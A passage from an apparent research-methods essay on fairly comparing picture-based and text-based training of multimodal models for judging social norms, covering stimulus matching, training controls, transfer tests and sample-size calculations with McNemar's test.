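
The comparison between the scene description and the matched picture matters most, and it is fair only if both contain the same facts. Models tend to do better with original material than with a version converted from it, so neither should be made from the other. The researchers could start from a list of facts, such as who is on crutches, who is holding the plate and how each boy reacts. Actors would stage the scene for a photographer while a writer described it from the same list. One group of people would then answer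 factual questions from the photograph, and another group would answer the same questions from the description. The researchers would drop any scene for which the two groups gave different answers.

The verdicts should also come from both groups, so that the answer key isn't based on only one form. Scenes on which the groups disagree would be worth keeping as a separate set, scored by how well a model matches the split in their verdicts.

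A model trained on mismatched pictures may learn to ignore pictures, which would lower its score on pictured cases and make matched pictures look more helpful than they are. Mismatched pictures are most useful for the written test, because if they improved written verdicts as much as matched pictures did, the content of the pictures could not be the reason for the improvement.

To keep training effort equal, the researchers should give each copy the same number of scenes and the same number of passes through its material, and spend equal effort tuning the settings for each condition. A picture may also take more computation than a paragraph, so it would be worth training one more copy with extra passes through the descriptions, until it has used as much computation as the copy trained on pictures.

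The same parts of the model should change in every condition. The simplest way to ensure this is to freeze the vision encoder and the connector and train only the language model. But if pictures help mainly by teaching the encoder to detect things such as who is next in line, freezing it would remove most of the benefit. A second version of the experiment, with every part free to change, would test this possibility.

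To test for transfer, the researchers should divide the material by norm as well as by scene. The main test should use only norms absent from training. For comparison, a smaller set should use new scenes about norms that were in training.

All four copies would then take three tests based on the same new scenes:

- In the written test, the model judges a scene description.
- In the pictured test, it judges a picture with a neutral act sentence, which prevents leakage.
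- In the acting test, it receives a picture and an ordinary goal, and the researchers record whether it reaches the goal and whether it keeps the norm.

Each test would consist of contrast pairs. In the acting test, both scenes in a pair would have the same goal, but only one would call for special consideration. If the boy at the salad bar is struggling in one scene and managing well in the other, a model that always stops to help would fail half the time.

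### How many cases the test needs

The comic-strip experiment had only 155 test items, too few to settle whether a four-point gain was real. The number required depends on how often the two models differ. Let $d$ be the share of items that exactly one of the models gets right, and let $g$ be the gap between their accuracies. For McNemar's test, the approximate number of items is

$$n = \frac{\left(z_{\alpha}\sqrt{d} + z_{\beta}\sqrt{d - g^2}\right)^2}{g^2}.$$

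Here $z_{\alpha} = 1.96$ sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, and $z_{\beta} = 0.84$ gives an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. If the models differ on 20% of items ($d = 0.20$) and the true gap is four points ($g = 0.04$), then $n$ is about 980 items. The better model would typically get about 118 of these right that the other got wrong, and the reverse would happen on about 78.

| Items on which the models differ | Items needed for a gap of four points | Items needed for a gap of two points |
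|---|---|---|
| 10% | 490 | 1,960 |
| 20% | 980 | 3,920 |
| 30% | 1,470 | 5,880 |

If two systems differ on 20% of items, a 155-item test has about a one in five chance of detecting a true four-point gap between them. If the researchers score contrast pairs, each pair counts as one item, so 980 items would mean 980 pairs.

A test of this size could also provide evidence against an advantage for pictures. If two models differed on 20% of 980 items but had the same accuracy, the 95% confidence interval for the accuracy gap would run from about −2.8 to +2.8 percentage points. That would rule out a four-point advantage but not a two-point one.

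Running three tests gives three chances of a false alarm. The standard correction keeps the overall risk at 5% by dividing that threshold by three for each test, which raises the requirement to about 1,310 items per test. Answers to items about the same norm also tend to be right or wrong together, so these items provide less information than the same number of unrelated ones. With 20 items per norm and a modest correlation of 0.05 between them, the requirement nearly doubles, to about 2,550 items covering some 130 norms. A test that large is feasible, since the one by Yerukola and colleagues covers 1,140 norms.

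Adding test items can't make up for too few training runs. Two copies of a model trained on identical material will differ by chance, and the calculation above only compares two particular copies. If accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of two points, five runs per condition would leave a standard error of about 1.3 points in the gap, however many items the test contains. Ten runs would reduce it to 0.9. A four-point gap is only about three times the standard error with five runs, so the researchers should plan for at least five runs per condition and publish every result.
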